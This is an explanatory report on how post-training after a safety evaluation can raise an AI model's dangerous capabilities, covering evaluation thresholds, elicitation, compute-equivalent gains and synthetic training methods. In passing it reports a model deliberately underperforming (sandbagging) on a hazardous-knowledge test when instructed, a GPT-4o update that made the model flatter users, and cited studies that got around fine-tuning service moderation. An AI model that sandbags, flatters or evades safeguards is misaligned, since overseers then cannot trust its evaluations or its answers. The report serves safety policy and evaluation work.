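# Capability gains from post-training changes made after a model's safety evaluation

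## What is tested before an AI model is released, and what can change afterwards?

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them before release for abilities that could contribute to severe harm, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer systems. Each test result describes one version of a model. Developers often train the model further after the test, both before release and in later updates, and some let customers or the public train it too. This training can make the model more capable than the tested version, possibly enough to pass a level of ability that the tests were meant to detect.

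All such later training is called *post-training*, which means any training after the initial large-scale training on text. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, capability improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing power at the time of use. Earlier improvements came largely from bigger models, more data and more computing power in initial training. When progress came mainly from new and larger models, a developer could test each one as it arrived. Post-training changes need less computing power and can follow one another quickly under a single product name.

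### How a model is made

A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights, which are adjusted during training. In *pre-training*, the developer trains the network on billions or trillions of examples, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. This produces a *base model*, which contains a broad range of information but is not yet ready for a particular use.

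Post-training usually begins with *supervised fine-tuning*, further training on example prompts paired with the desired answers. People or existing models write these answers for the models in ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Reinforcement learning follows. The model produces answers, a reward signal scores them, and training makes answers like the higher-scoring ones more likely. The signal may come from human preferences or, in *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, from an automatic check, such as whether a sum is correct or a program passes its tests. Many of the tasks and answers in post-training are now *synthetic data*, written by a model or program instead of a person.

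Developers save copies of a model's weights during training. Each copy is called a *checkpoint*, or a "snapshot" at some companies. Developers typically alternate rounds of post-training and testing until the model meets its specification, so one model name can cover many checkpoints. It can also cover variants. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 mentions a "helpful-only" version without any safeguards, which the company used in some of its tests.

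The developer then builds the model into a product, adding web access, filters and *scaffolding*, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in many steps. After release, the developer often updates the model by fine-tuning its existing weights again, which avoids the cost of repeating pre-training and lets capabilities accumulate from one round to the next.

### From a threat to a score

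A dangerous-capability evaluation starts with a *threat model*, an account of who might cause harm, how they might do it, and what currently hinders them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes how AI developers in this industry body carry out the next steps. Experts look for a bottleneck, a step that currently defeats most would-be attackers. Testers write tasks that stand in for that step and choose a score that would concern them. The score serves as evidence about a *capability threshold*, the level of dangerous ability at which a developer or a rule requires stronger safeguards.

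OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released that September, shows the steps from a risk threshold to a test result. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry concerns meaningful help to novices in creating known severe threats. The company hypothesizes that novices struggle most with laboratory work, especially with the unwritten know-how needed to find out why an experiment failed, so it ran four sets of questions on laboratory skill. One set has 322 virology problems, each with a laboratory scenario and four to ten statements. A model earns credit for a problem only if it chooses every true statement and no false one. On this set, 36 virologists averaged 22.1%. OpenAI set its cutoff at 31%, roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, and Astra scored 55.78%.

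| Test | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| Errors in published laboratory protocols | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory protocols | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

With refusals counted as correct, Astra was above the line on three of the four tests, and OpenAI decided to treat it as High. The company called this a precaution, which is fair, since a good score on written questions does not prove that a novice with the model could succeed in a lab. OpenAI also suspects that two of the tests are at or near saturation, the point at which strong models all score about as well as the test allows. A saturated test also cannot show a gain from later training.

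OpenAI's policy requires adequate safeguards before release for a model rated High, and during development as well for one rated Critical. Astra reached Critical in cybersecurity. One of the two conditions for that level is the ability to find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human intervention. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened its protections, and that it planned to give the most advanced cyber functions only to a small group of testers at first.

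Anthropic words its thresholds similarly. A model has "CB-1" capabilities if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. It has "CB-2" capabilities if it can substitute for the scarce specialists a team would need to develop novel weapons. Anthropic acknowledges that it is hard to say with full confidence whether a model has passed CB-1, and it treats Claude Opus 5 as having done so. The resulting protections include automatic screening of conversations in real time and security against theft of the weights. Anthropic judged that the model had not reached CB-2.

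### Elicitation, and the difference between capability and inclination

Scores also depend on *elicitation*, the testers' effort to get a model's best performance through prompting, tools or fine-tuning. The evaluation organisation METR warns in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that an evaluation without elicitation may significantly underestimate dangerous capabilities. METR quotes OpenAI's policy, which treats any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what may emerge in real use.

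A model's capability is what it can do, and its inclination (often called "propensity" in the technical literature) is what it tends to do. An update that OpenAI made to GPT-4o in April 2025 changed an inclination. The model began to flatter users and validate their doubts and anger, and OpenAI started to withdraw the update three days later. Refusing is also an inclination, so a model trained to decline questions about pathogens may still know the answers. Because refusals can hide what a model can do, testers often use a version with few or no refusals, or correct the score to account for them.

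OpenAI counts each refusal as a success to get a cautious upper estimate. This correction can be large. On the tacit-knowledge test in the table, it moved Astra from well below the line to above it. It can also mislead, because a model that refuses more often gets a higher score. Astra refused more often than earlier models on some of the tests, and OpenAI attributes the very large jumps in some scores mostly to this safety training, not to new ability. Deliberate underperformance, or *sandbagging*, lowers scores instead. When OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. Anyone comparing scores before and after post-training therefore has to check whether the model's ability changed or only how readily it displays that ability.

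### What a passing result asserts

If a model stays below every threshold, the testers have shown only that they could not get this checkpoint to score higher on these tasks with the methods they used. Releasing the model on that basis requires assuming that the tasks track the real bottleneck to causing harm, that attackers cannot get much more out of the model than the testers did, and that the released model resembles the tested one.

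The Frontier Model Forum recommends testing a model that is identical or very similar to the deployed one and already includes the key fine-tuning. Some developers have tried a method that takes fewer resources, evaluating a nearby checkpoint and using automated measurements to confirm that later changes stay within acceptable bounds. As of April 2025, the Forum did not yet consider these techniques reliable. It also suggested that developers treat results as valid for a limited time or leave room for improvement in elicitation. This room is a *safety margin*, the gap between the test result that triggers action and the level of capability that would be dangerous. The wider the margin, the more capability a model can gain before the earlier result stops being informative and the developer needs a new test.

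Test scores also often seem to overstate what a system can do in practice, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The report uses the term "evaluation gap" for the failure of test performance to predict real-world usefulness or risk. Even if a model is less useful in a real laboratory than its scores suggest, another round of training may still make it considerably better than the version that was tested.

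### When later training outdates the result

A tested model can change even before it is released. The Forum estimates that a bottleneck assessment of a model near a threshold takes from a few days to a couple of weeks once the testers have a candidate, and longer if they find something unexpected. If post-training continues during that time, the results describe an earlier checkpoint than the developer's current one. Anthropic evaluates several snapshots during training, then bases its final judgement on both the release candidate and the trend leading up to it. This is sensible, but outside testers do not always get the final version. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, tested pre-release checkpoints of Astra, and outsiders often find it hard to establish how much such a checkpoint differs from the released model.

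A model can also change through updates after release. OpenAI launched GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024 and had made five major updates to it by the following May. These focused on personality and helpfulness, but each involved new post-training, often combining many small adjustments that the company had first tested individually. At that time, OpenAI's checks for severe risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, applied to "potentially frontier models", so whether an update received them depended on a prior judgement about how capable it was likely to be. Many company policies now contain a *re-evaluation trigger*, a stated change in a model or its use that requires new testing, but the triggers vary considerably in what they cover.

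Finally, someone other than the developer may do the training. Several companies sell fine-tuning as a service, in which the customer uploads examples and gets access to a modified model while the company keeps the weights. Other developers publish the weights for anyone to download and cannot recall them afterwards. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, cite several studies in which researchers got around the moderation on fine-tuning services. The paper recommends that companies report results both for a model without safeguards ("pre-mitigation") and for the version with safeguards that the public uses.

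Such reporting would cover only part of what an outsider can do. Fine-tuning that removes refusals exposes an ability the model already had, which a good test of the pre-mitigation version should have measured. Fine-tuning can also teach a model to do something it previously did badly or not at all, and testers will miss this unless they try comparable training themselves. The training need not be extensive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites researchers who produced highly capable models by fine-tuning on as few as 1,000 examples from a stronger model. If the weights are downloadable, the developer may never see the modified version and so would not know to test it.

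### What "unanticipated" can mean

People may mean different failures when they call a capability gain unanticipated. Sometimes testers correctly measured the right ability in the right version, but nobody forecast how much later training would raise it. Better forecasts or a wider safety margin would help in such cases.

In other cases nobody tested the ability. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of an evaluation based on the view that thinking up new biological threats is a bottleneck. A model could fail it and still help an attacker in ways that no task covers. Post-training makes such omissions more likely to matter because it can affect skills the developer did not target. Anthropic did not train Claude Opus 5 specifically for cyber tasks, yet the model surpassed its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.8, in that field, which the company attributes to general improvement. Anthropic found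 this gain because it tested for cyber skills, and would have missed a similar one in a field without tests.

Testers may also examine the wrong version of a model, so their score, even if accurate, applies to a checkpoint that nobody uses. The remedy is to test the model in service, which requires knowing when it has changed. These failures can occur together, and fixing one does not fix the others. For example, a developer that runs the same tasks on every new version will always have a current result but will keep missing any ability those tasks don't test.

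## How much can post-training raise a model's capabilities?

A round of post-training can raise a model's test scores by anywhere from almost nothing to tens of percentage points. The gain depends on the task, how good the model already was at it, and how much computing power the developer uses. Two early studies, from 2023 and 2024, measured such gains. Developers have since moved to stronger models and much more post-training, so these studies are now useful mainly as a baseline for judging the releases of 2025 and 2026.

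### Compute-equivalent gain

A ten-point gain on a mathematics test can represent a very different amount of progress from a ten-point gain on a general-knowledge quiz. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) puts such gains on a common scale by converting them into *compute*, the amount of computation used in training. More pre-training compute generally makes a model more capable, and the *compute-equivalent gain* is the factor by which it would have to increase to produce the same improvement. If a fine-tuned model performs as well as a similar model with five times the training compute and no fine-tuning, the gain is 5.

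The estimate takes four steps:

1. Measure the performance *p* of a model with training compute *C* and no enhancement.
2. Measure the performance *p\** of a model with the same compute *C* and the enhancement.
3. Estimate the compute *C′* that a model without the enhancement would need to reach *p\**.
4. Divide *C′* by *C*.

The third step is the hardest because it concerns a model that usually doesn't exist. Davidson and colleagues used other researchers' published results and ran no experiments. When a small model with an enhancement beat a larger model without it, the ratio of the larger model's training compute to the smaller model's gave a lower bound on the gain.

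In other cases they had to assume how scores grow with compute. For example, one technique trains an answer-checking model on feedback about every step of a mathematical solution, whereas earlier work used feedback on only the final answer. It raised test scores by about 8 percentage points. A model with roughly 200 times the compute, using the older kind of feedback, scored 20 points higher. If scores rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, an 8-point gain is equivalent to multiplying compute by 200^(8/20), or about 8.

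### The 2023 estimates

The paper sorts "post-training enhancements" into five kinds. The term is broader than "post-training" because it includes prompting and scaffolding, which don't change the model's weights.

| Kind | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Computation per use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Fine-tuning a model to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | Over 20 on factual, mathematical and date questions | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
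| Prompting | Getting the model to reason step by step | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times |
| Scaffolding | An agent that explores many possible actions and reflects on failures | Over 10 on a programming test | None | About 80 times |
| Choice of solution | A second model rates 100 answers and submits the best | Over 26 on a mathematics test | About 0.05% | 200 times |
| Data | Fine-tuning on programming puzzles that models wrote themselves | Over 22 on a programming test | About 0.04% | Unchanged |

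Epoch AI, a research organisation that collaborated on the study, published a web summary with the same title, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. The main result is that some enhancements improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would, at less than 1% of the cost. That cost covers only computation. The step-by-step feedback in the example above took negligible compute, but people had to label 800,000 reasoning steps.

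Gains from better training data are the most directly relevant to later changes in a model's training, and they vary widely. Minerva is the language model PaLM fine-tuned on scientific papers that were cleaned in a way that kept the formulas intact. It gained a factor of about 5 on two easier science and mathematics benchmarks. On two harder ones it gained a factor of more than 67, since the version with 8 billion parameters (weights) beat an ordinary PaLM with 540 billion. Minerva was also the most compute-intensive case, at about 10% of the original training compute. Orca, a model with 13 billion parameters, was trained on detailed explanations by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It gained a factor of about 10 using 2.5% of its original training compute. That method needs a stronger model as teacher, so it cannot improve the strongest models.

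A model can train on programming puzzles it writes itself, without a teacher. It proposes solutions, a computer runs them, and the model trains on the ones that work. This helped a very small model more than making it 22 times larger would have. However, the test counted a problem as solved if any of 100 attempts succeeded, and the comparison model had no fine-tuning for programming. Davidson and colleagues expect a smaller gain over a more competitive baseline.

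### How far the figures depend on the benchmark

The estimated gain from post-training can vary widely between benchmarks. OpenAI fine-tuned InstructGPT, an early model, on human demonstrations and then on human preferences, using about 0.3% of the pre-training compute. The estimated gain is more than 3,900 for following instructions, which the preference training rewarded. It is more than 130 on a few other language benchmarks, and many show no gain. Similarly, the tool-using model in the table did no better at translation, even though one of its tools was a translator.

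Very large values can also come from a weak comparison. If extra pre-training hardly improves scores on a test, even a modest improvement from fine-tuning appears equivalent to an enormous increase in compute. Estimated with a fitted line, Minerva's gain on one mathematics benchmark is 1,700, or 1.2 million when the model also answers each question many times and submits the most common answer. Davidson and colleagues call some of these estimates implausibly high. They also note that the largest PaLM model had too little training for its size, which exaggerates the benefit of any technique measured against it. They found a smaller benefit from step-by-step reasoning when they recalculated it with newer models.

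If a post-training change raises a model's score on one test as much as 20 times the pre-training compute would, the model still isn't as good overall as one trained with that much compute, because extra pre-training usually helps on many more tasks. The estimates do support the modest claim that cheap changes often bring improvements that would be expensive to get from pre-training. Safety testers can't use them to predict how much a biology or hacking score will rise, since nobody estimated the gain on such tests.

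### METR's experiment with GPT-4

In March 2024 METR published an experiment on how much a developer's post-training improves a model's performance on multi-step tasks, and how much further outsiders can improve it. METR used the raw pre-trained GPT-4, the first released version and the June 2023 update. It left out GPT-4 Turbo, which probably had a different base model, because any difference in its score might have come from pre-training.

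Each model ran as an agent, in scaffolding that let it repeatedly reason or act. The basic agent could only run system commands and Python programs. METR then tried three improvements with the June model. The first used OpenAI's own format for messages and tool calls. The second added tools for structured reasoning, file editing, web browsing and vision. The third had the model propose eight actions at every step and used a reward model to pick the best. The reward model was a copy of GPT-4 fine-tuned on 8,947 human ratings of actions.

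The agents attempted 195 tasks in 12 families. The tasks included repairing faulty servers, building a small web service, copying a simple online game, solving two very easy hacking exercises, running a machine-learning experiment and answering hard science questions with web access. Question answering and reasoning made up about 60% of the total weight, and cybersecurity only 2%. METR had not used any of the tasks while developing its agents. It allowed 500,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per task, by which point performance had levelled off.

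The basic agent succeeded on 5% (±2 points) of the tasks with the raw model and 30% (±6 points) with the June version. The difference was 26 points before rounding, about as much as METR's best agent gained when METR replaced GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4. METR's own improvements raised the success rate from 30% to 38%, but this gain was not statistically significant, and the true gain could be zero or somewhat more than 8 points.

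METR concluded that evaluators should fine-tune a model to follow instructions and act as a basic agent before testing it. Someone who tested only the raw GPT-4 would have seen a 5% success rate in a model that later reached 30%. METR also concluded, more tentatively, that it may be hard to raise a model's abilities dramatically once a developer has competently fine-tuned it to act as an agent, though it still expected substantial room for improvement.

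The numbers could be too high or too low. METR chose tasks that it expected these agents to find neither trivial nor impossible, which tends to exaggerate differences between them. It also spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model. On the other hand, METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's service, which at the time offered supervised fine-tuning but not reinforcement learning. It also did not try some obvious techniques, such as training the agent on human demonstrations. And the tasks resembled ones that OpenAI had probably already optimised for, so more dangerous skills may have had more room to improve.

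### The move of compute into post-training

METR ran its experiment before developers began spending heavily on reinforcement learning. Until then, most language models had used about 100 times more compute for pre-training than for post-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Around September 2024, researchers found ways to scale up the training of *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI estimates that these methods let a developer cut pre-training compute roughly tenfold without losing performance. In its example, a model with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of the new post-training would match one with $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of the old kind.

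Compute for this kind of post-training is growing tenfold every four months, according to one estimate that Epoch AI cites. Such growth cannot last, because if post-training starts at 1% of pre-training compute, two tenfold increases make them equal, and another would require a much larger total budget. In September 2025, Epoch AI expected the trend to last not much more than a year.

Some developers have already used more compute to post-train a model than went into pre-training its base. *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) reports this for a coding model from Cursor, the maker of a popular programming tool. The 2023 headline figure of "less than 1% of the cost" therefore no longer describes the most compute-intensive post-training, although small fine-tuning jobs remain cheap.

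Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* applies the compute-equivalent gain to this newer training. It compares pairs of models that probably share a base, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1. It uses an S-shaped curve fitted to older models to estimate how much pre-training compute would have produced o1's score. On a benchmark of PhD-level science questions, the gain is about 9x. Across several pairs and tests, the central estimate is 10x, but individual values range from 1x to 100x.

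A comparison of two Claude models suggests that roughly half of that gain comes from the training and half from letting the model think for longer. The split is uncertain because it assumes that the newer Claude is just the older one with reasoning training, and because the newer one writes two to three times as much even with extended thinking turned off. Reasoning training also seems to help broadly, since only about 10% of the benchmarks that Epoch AI examined showed essentially no improvement. But benchmarks tend to consist of tasks with answers that are easy to check, and those tasks are also the easiest to train on.

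A broader measure of capability is consistent with post-training having a large effect. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* finds that the best models improved by about 8 points a year on its combined index before April 2024, and by about 15 points a year afterwards. The acceleration roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models, but the timing doesn't separate their effect from that of other changes in the same period. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* attributes 18 months of OpenAI's progress to post-training alone, arguing that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all share GPT-4o's base. Epoch AI thinks o3 may well be built on GPT-4.1 instead, so releases with a known base are a better test.

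### Before and after, on the same base

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025 and an update, R1-0528, that May. Alibaba Cloud's *DeepSeek-R1-0528* confirms that both models use the same base model and that only the post-training method changed. In its Hugging Face model card, *DeepSeek R1 0528*, DeepSeek calls the update a "minor version upgrade" and attributes the improvement to more computing power and better algorithms during post-training.

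| Benchmark | R1 | R1-0528 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMMT 2025 (competition mathematics) | 41.7 | 79.4 | +37.7 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 70.0 | 87.5 | +17.5 |
| Aider-Polyglot (programming in several languages) | 53.3 | 71.6 | +18.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science) | 71.5 | 81.0 | +9.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 8.5 | 17.7 | +9.2 |
| SWE Verified (repairing real software) | 49.2 | 57.6 | +8.4 |
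| MMLU-Pro (broad academic knowledge) | 84.0 | 85.0 | +1.0 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 30.1 | 27.8 | −2.3 |

The gains are largest in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer. Scores on tests that depend more on stored knowledge hardly changed or fell slightly. Part of the improvement comes from longer thinking. On the AIME questions, the average answer grew from 12,000 tokens to 23,000. Each answer therefore takes more computation, but anyone who downloads the new weights gets the higher score without devising a better prompt.

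DeepSeek ran these tests itself, but an outside firm also found a gain. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that the testing firm Artificial Analysis raised the model's score on its overall index from 60 to 68. The gain from OpenAI's o1 to o3 on that index was also 8 points.

DeepSeek then used the new model's written reasoning to post-train Alibaba's Qwen3 8B base model. The resulting model scored 86.0 on the 2024 AIME, compared with 76.0 for Alibaba's own post-trained version. On the PhD-level science questions, it scored slightly lower, 61.1 compared with 62.0. Different post-training of the same weights can therefore produce models that differ by 10 points on one test and hardly at all on another.

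An even cleaner comparison is between the same model before and after a single training run. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company Xiaomi, gives this comparison for two models that were already capable agents before reinforcement learning began. Xiaomi had trained both on examples of agents at work, then briefly applied supervised fine-tuning. In each step of the main run, the model made 16 attempts at each of 1,568 tasks, and graders scored the attempts. The larger model, Pro, rose from 58.4 to 72.6 on DeepSWE, a software-engineering benchmark, in a run that cost $2.6 million. The smaller model, Flash, rose from 48.7 to 65.7 for $0.9 million. Scores also rose on benchmarks of office workflows, visual programming and cybersecurity, all of which the training tasks covered.

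After its run, Flash scored well above Pro's starting score. Pro's pre-training took about 1.75 times as much compute as Flash's, counting compute as active parameters times training tokens, so Flash's compute-equivalent gain on this benchmark is at least 1.75. The true value may be far higher. Such a bound can't exceed the compute ratio between the two models available, which is one reason published estimates are hard to compare.

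Companies that specialise in programming report similar gains. Cursor made Composer 1.5 from the same pre-trained model as Composer 1, using 20 times as much reinforcement learning, and found the largest improvements on difficult tasks. *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update* (Baronio, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a Cognition model built on the same pre-trained model as SWE-1.5. An unfinished version, trained with about 100 times more compute for reinforcement learning, scored 11% higher than SWE-1.5 on a software-engineering benchmark.

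### Is a well-tuned model hard to improve?

METR's second lesson is not a general rule. R1 was already a strong reasoning model, and another round of post-training still cut its error rate on AIME 2025 from 30% to 12.5%. METR's claim applies more directly to Xiaomi's models, which had already learned to act as agents and still gained 14 and 17 points on agent tasks. Both gains are larger than the 8 points METR got from GPT-4, though on different tests.

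People who can reach a model only through its developer's service may still find dramatic gains hard to get, at least with methods like METR's. METR was an outsider with limited access and worked mainly on prompts, tools and the choice between candidate actions, whereas DeepSeek and Xiaomi had the weights and ran large-scale reinforcement learning.

An outside company can do much more if it has the model's weights. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from May 2026, describes a model built on Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot had published. Cursor used 25 times more synthetic tasks than for Composer 2, which was also built on Kimi K2.5, and made the tasks harder as the model improved. It reports a substantial improvement. Cursor also mentions further pre-training, so some of the gain may not come from post-training. Either way, Moonshot could not have measured the resulting abilities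 when it released Kimi K2.5.

There are also signs of diminishing returns. An 11% higher score is a modest gain for 100 times more compute, although the run was still under way and a percentage on one benchmark is a crude measure of ability. Returns may be better in a field where a model has had little training, a possibility METR raised for dangerous skills in 2024. The table for R1 shows how uneven the gains from one update can be. A developer that adds a new subject to its training tasks may therefore see a large jump in that subject, even if the model is already well tuned for everything else.

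## Why does harder synthetic training data make a model more capable?

A model learns little from practising tasks it already does reliably, so Cursor made its synthetic tasks harder as Composer 2.5 improved. Developers use synthetic data partly because having people write large numbers of difficult tasks is slow and expensive.

Harder tasks help for different reasons in the two main kinds of post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, a good answer to a hard task contains steps that the model wouldn't reliably take on its own, and the model learns to imitate them. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from the difference between its better and worse attempts, so it needs tasks that it solves only some of the time.

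### Evol-Instruct

Many current methods build on Evol-Instruct, a procedure that turns simple instructions into harder ones. It comes from *WizardLM* (2023), a paper that Xu, Sun and colleagues published at a conference the following year. The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect seed instructions. The researchers took 52,000 fairly simple ones from Alpaca, an earlier public dataset.
2. Have ChatGPT rewrite each instruction, using one of six prompts chosen at random. Five of the prompts make the instruction harder: they ask for an extra constraint, a deeper question, more specific concepts, more reasoning steps, or complicated input such as a table or code. The sixth adds variety by asking for a new instruction on a rarer topic in the same field.
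3. Discard failed rewrites. A rewrite fails if it adds nothing to the original, if ChatGPT can only apologise briefly in reply, if the reply contains nothing but punctuation and filler words, or if the rewrite has copied phrases from the rewriting prompt.
4. Repeat the process on the surviving instructions. After four rounds, the researchers had about 250,000.

ChatGPT also answered the instructions, and the model being trained learned from these pairs of instructions and answers. In this made-up example, a harmless instruction goes through three rounds.

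| Round | Change | Instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | | Write a packing list for a weekend trip. |
| 1 | Add constraints | Write a packing list for a weekend hiking trip in October, using one 30-litre backpack and no more than 15 items. |
| 2 | Add reasoning steps | Write a packing list for a weekend hiking trip in October, using one 30-litre backpack and no more than 15 items. Estimate each item's weight, and if the total exceeds 6 kg, explain which items to remove first. |
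| 3 | Add variety | Plan how two cyclists should divide shared repair tools between their bags on a ten-day tour. |

Anyone can answer the seed instruction with a generic list. The round 2 version requires the writer to choose items, estimate their weights, add them up, compare the total with a limit and rank the items by importance. Training on good answers to such instructions gives a model examples of all these steps carried out together.

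Human judges compared the trained model's answers with ChatGPT's. On the hardest test instructions, rated 8 or more out of 10 for difficulty, they preferred the trained model's answers 42.9% of the time and ChatGPT's 35.0%. Across all difficulty levels, they preferred ChatGPT's answers, 40.8% to 28.0%. The researchers also used GPT-4 as a judge, and it did not rate the trained model ahead of ChatGPT on the hard instructions. The advantage is also doubtful because ChatGPT wrote the answers that the model learned to imitate, and because a judge can prefer an answer without checking that it is right.

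Evol-Instruct also limits how difficult its training tasks can be, because its filter discards any instruction that ChatGPT, the teacher model, cannot at least attempt. The filter does not check whether ChatGPT's answers are correct. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards avoids this limit on difficulty because an automatic check can accept a solution that no teacher has produced.

### Why reinforcement learning needs both successes and failures

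In a common form of reinforcement learning called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the model attempts each task several times, and the training program compares each attempt with the rest of the group. Kabra, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-Hop Reasoning*, give the formula for an attempt's "advantage":

advantage = (reward for this attempt − average reward in the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

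Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative one less likely. Suppose a model makes eight attempts, and each earns 1 for success or 0 for failure. If only one succeeds, its advantage is about +2.65 and that of each failure is about −0.38, so training strongly reinforces the rare success. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the attempts, even though generating and checking them used compute.

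If the model succeeds on each attempt with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, all eight succeed with probability *p*⁸ and all eight fail with probability (1 − *p*)⁸. The chance of a mixed group, with both successes and failures, is therefore 1 − *p*⁸ − (1 − *p*)⁸. For groups of 16, the size Xiaomi used for MiMo-V2.6, the exponents are 16 instead of 8.

| Success rate on the task | Chance that a group of 8 is mixed | Chance that a group of 16 is mixed |
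|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | Over 99.9% |
| 20% or 80% | 83% | 97% |
| 10% or 90% | 57% | 81% |
| 2% or 98% | 15% | 28% |

Suppose a model attempts each of 1,000 tasks eight times and succeeds on half of its attempts. About 992 tasks will then have both successes and failures, which training can learn from. Once training raises the success rate to 98%, only about 149 tasks will have both. Doubling the number of attempts per task would double the computation needed, and most tasks would still provide no training signal.

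Making the tasks harder works better. Suppose each task was a single step, which the model now gets right 98% of the time. If the developer chains 11 such steps into one task, the model completes it about 80% of the time (0.98¹¹), and 83% of groups are mixed again. With 34 steps, the success rate is about 50%, and nearly every group is mixed. This assumes that errors are independent and that the model never corrects one, but it shows how a model can still learn a lot from practicing a skill it seems to have mastered, when a longer task requires that skill many times.

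Tasks can also be too hard. At a 2% success rate, 85% of groups contain only failures. If training on other tasks raises the model's success rate to 20%, the chance of a mixed group rises to 83%, so a task that was almost useless early in training can become useful later. Partial credit also helps because two failed attempts can then earn different rewards.

### Tasks that keep pace with the model

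A developer can automate this adjustment. In *Evolutionary Task Discovery*, Ye, Yin and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's o4-mini write small programming puzzles for another model to solve. The model might have to predict a program's output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program from a description and examples. The training program can check every answer by running the code.

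The method, EvoTD, changes the puzzles in two ways. "Attribute mutation" keeps the algorithm but makes the instance harder, for example with a larger input or a deeper tree. "Skill crossover" creates puzzles that need a combination of techniques not yet in the collection. The current model then attempts each puzzle several times and, based on the calculation above, the researchers keep only those it solves on some attempts and fails on others. As the model improves, this filter removes puzzles that have become easy and admits ones that were previously impossible. For some puzzles that the model never solves, o4-mini adds a hint to make them solvable.

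The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, for three rounds and tested it on two programming and three mathematics benchmarks. They reported the success rate on a single attempt (pass@1) and the chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeds (pass@8).

| Version of Qwen3-4B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 39.1 | 55.1 |
| Trained with Evol-Instruct tasks | 41.2 | 54.2 |
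| EvoTD without attribute mutation | 43.9 | 60.5 |
| EvoTD without skill crossover | 44.4 | 61.1 |
| Full EvoTD | 45.2 | 61.6 |

All the training tasks were about programs, yet the average mathematics score rose by 6.4 points, slightly more than the programming score did. A tester who looked only at the subject of the training data would not have expected the gain in mathematics.

Attribute mutation and skill crossover each add only about a point. Most of the gain remains without either one, so much of it probably comes from what the versions share, including the filter and an even spread of starting skills. The mixed-group calculation also doesn't fully explain the benefit of mutation, because it lowered the model's average success rate only from 56.7% to 51.4%, and a group of eight at either rate is almost always mixed. The larger instances may help by discouraging shortcuts that work only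 on small ones, which is how Ye and colleagues interpret the result.

They also argue that Evol-Instruct made the model's solutions too uniform, since its pass@8 score fell below that of the untrained model. That fall comes almost entirely from one programming benchmark, where pass@8 dropped from 68.3 to 54.8, while the score on the other four rose or barely moved. The explanation still has some independent support. Repeatedly asking a model to make a problem harder can produce many versions of the same problem, and only 24.2% of the Evol-Instruct tasks had a unique combination of skills, compared with 32.7% for EvoTD.

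### Harder tasks, same amount of data

Developers who make training tasks harder often add more of them too, which makes it difficult to tell which change helped. *Skill2Env* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that held the number of examples fixed. The researchers started from public "skills", which are packages of instructions and tools that teach an agent to do a certain kind of job. A model turned each package into a complete task with files, tools and a marking scheme. For example, a package about processing documents could become a task in which the agent must reconcile conflicting records.

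The team then had Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the model they planned to train, attempt each task. If it scored above 0.7 out of 1, another model analyzed how it had succeeded and made the task harder. That model could choose from 100 "difficulty patterns", such as splitting the relevant facts among more sources, adding near-identical files, or making later steps depend on earlier results.

To measure the effect on training, the team collected 500 successful solutions by a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, to the tasks from each stage. They fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen on each set and tested each copy on seven agent benchmarks. They also tracked how DeepSeek performed on 500 tasks that had gone through both rounds of hardening.

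| Rounds of hardening | DeepSeek's full-mark rate | DeepSeek's average number of turns | Qwen's average score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48.4% | 25.9 | 40.58 |
| 1 | 24.8% | 36.5 | 42.51 |
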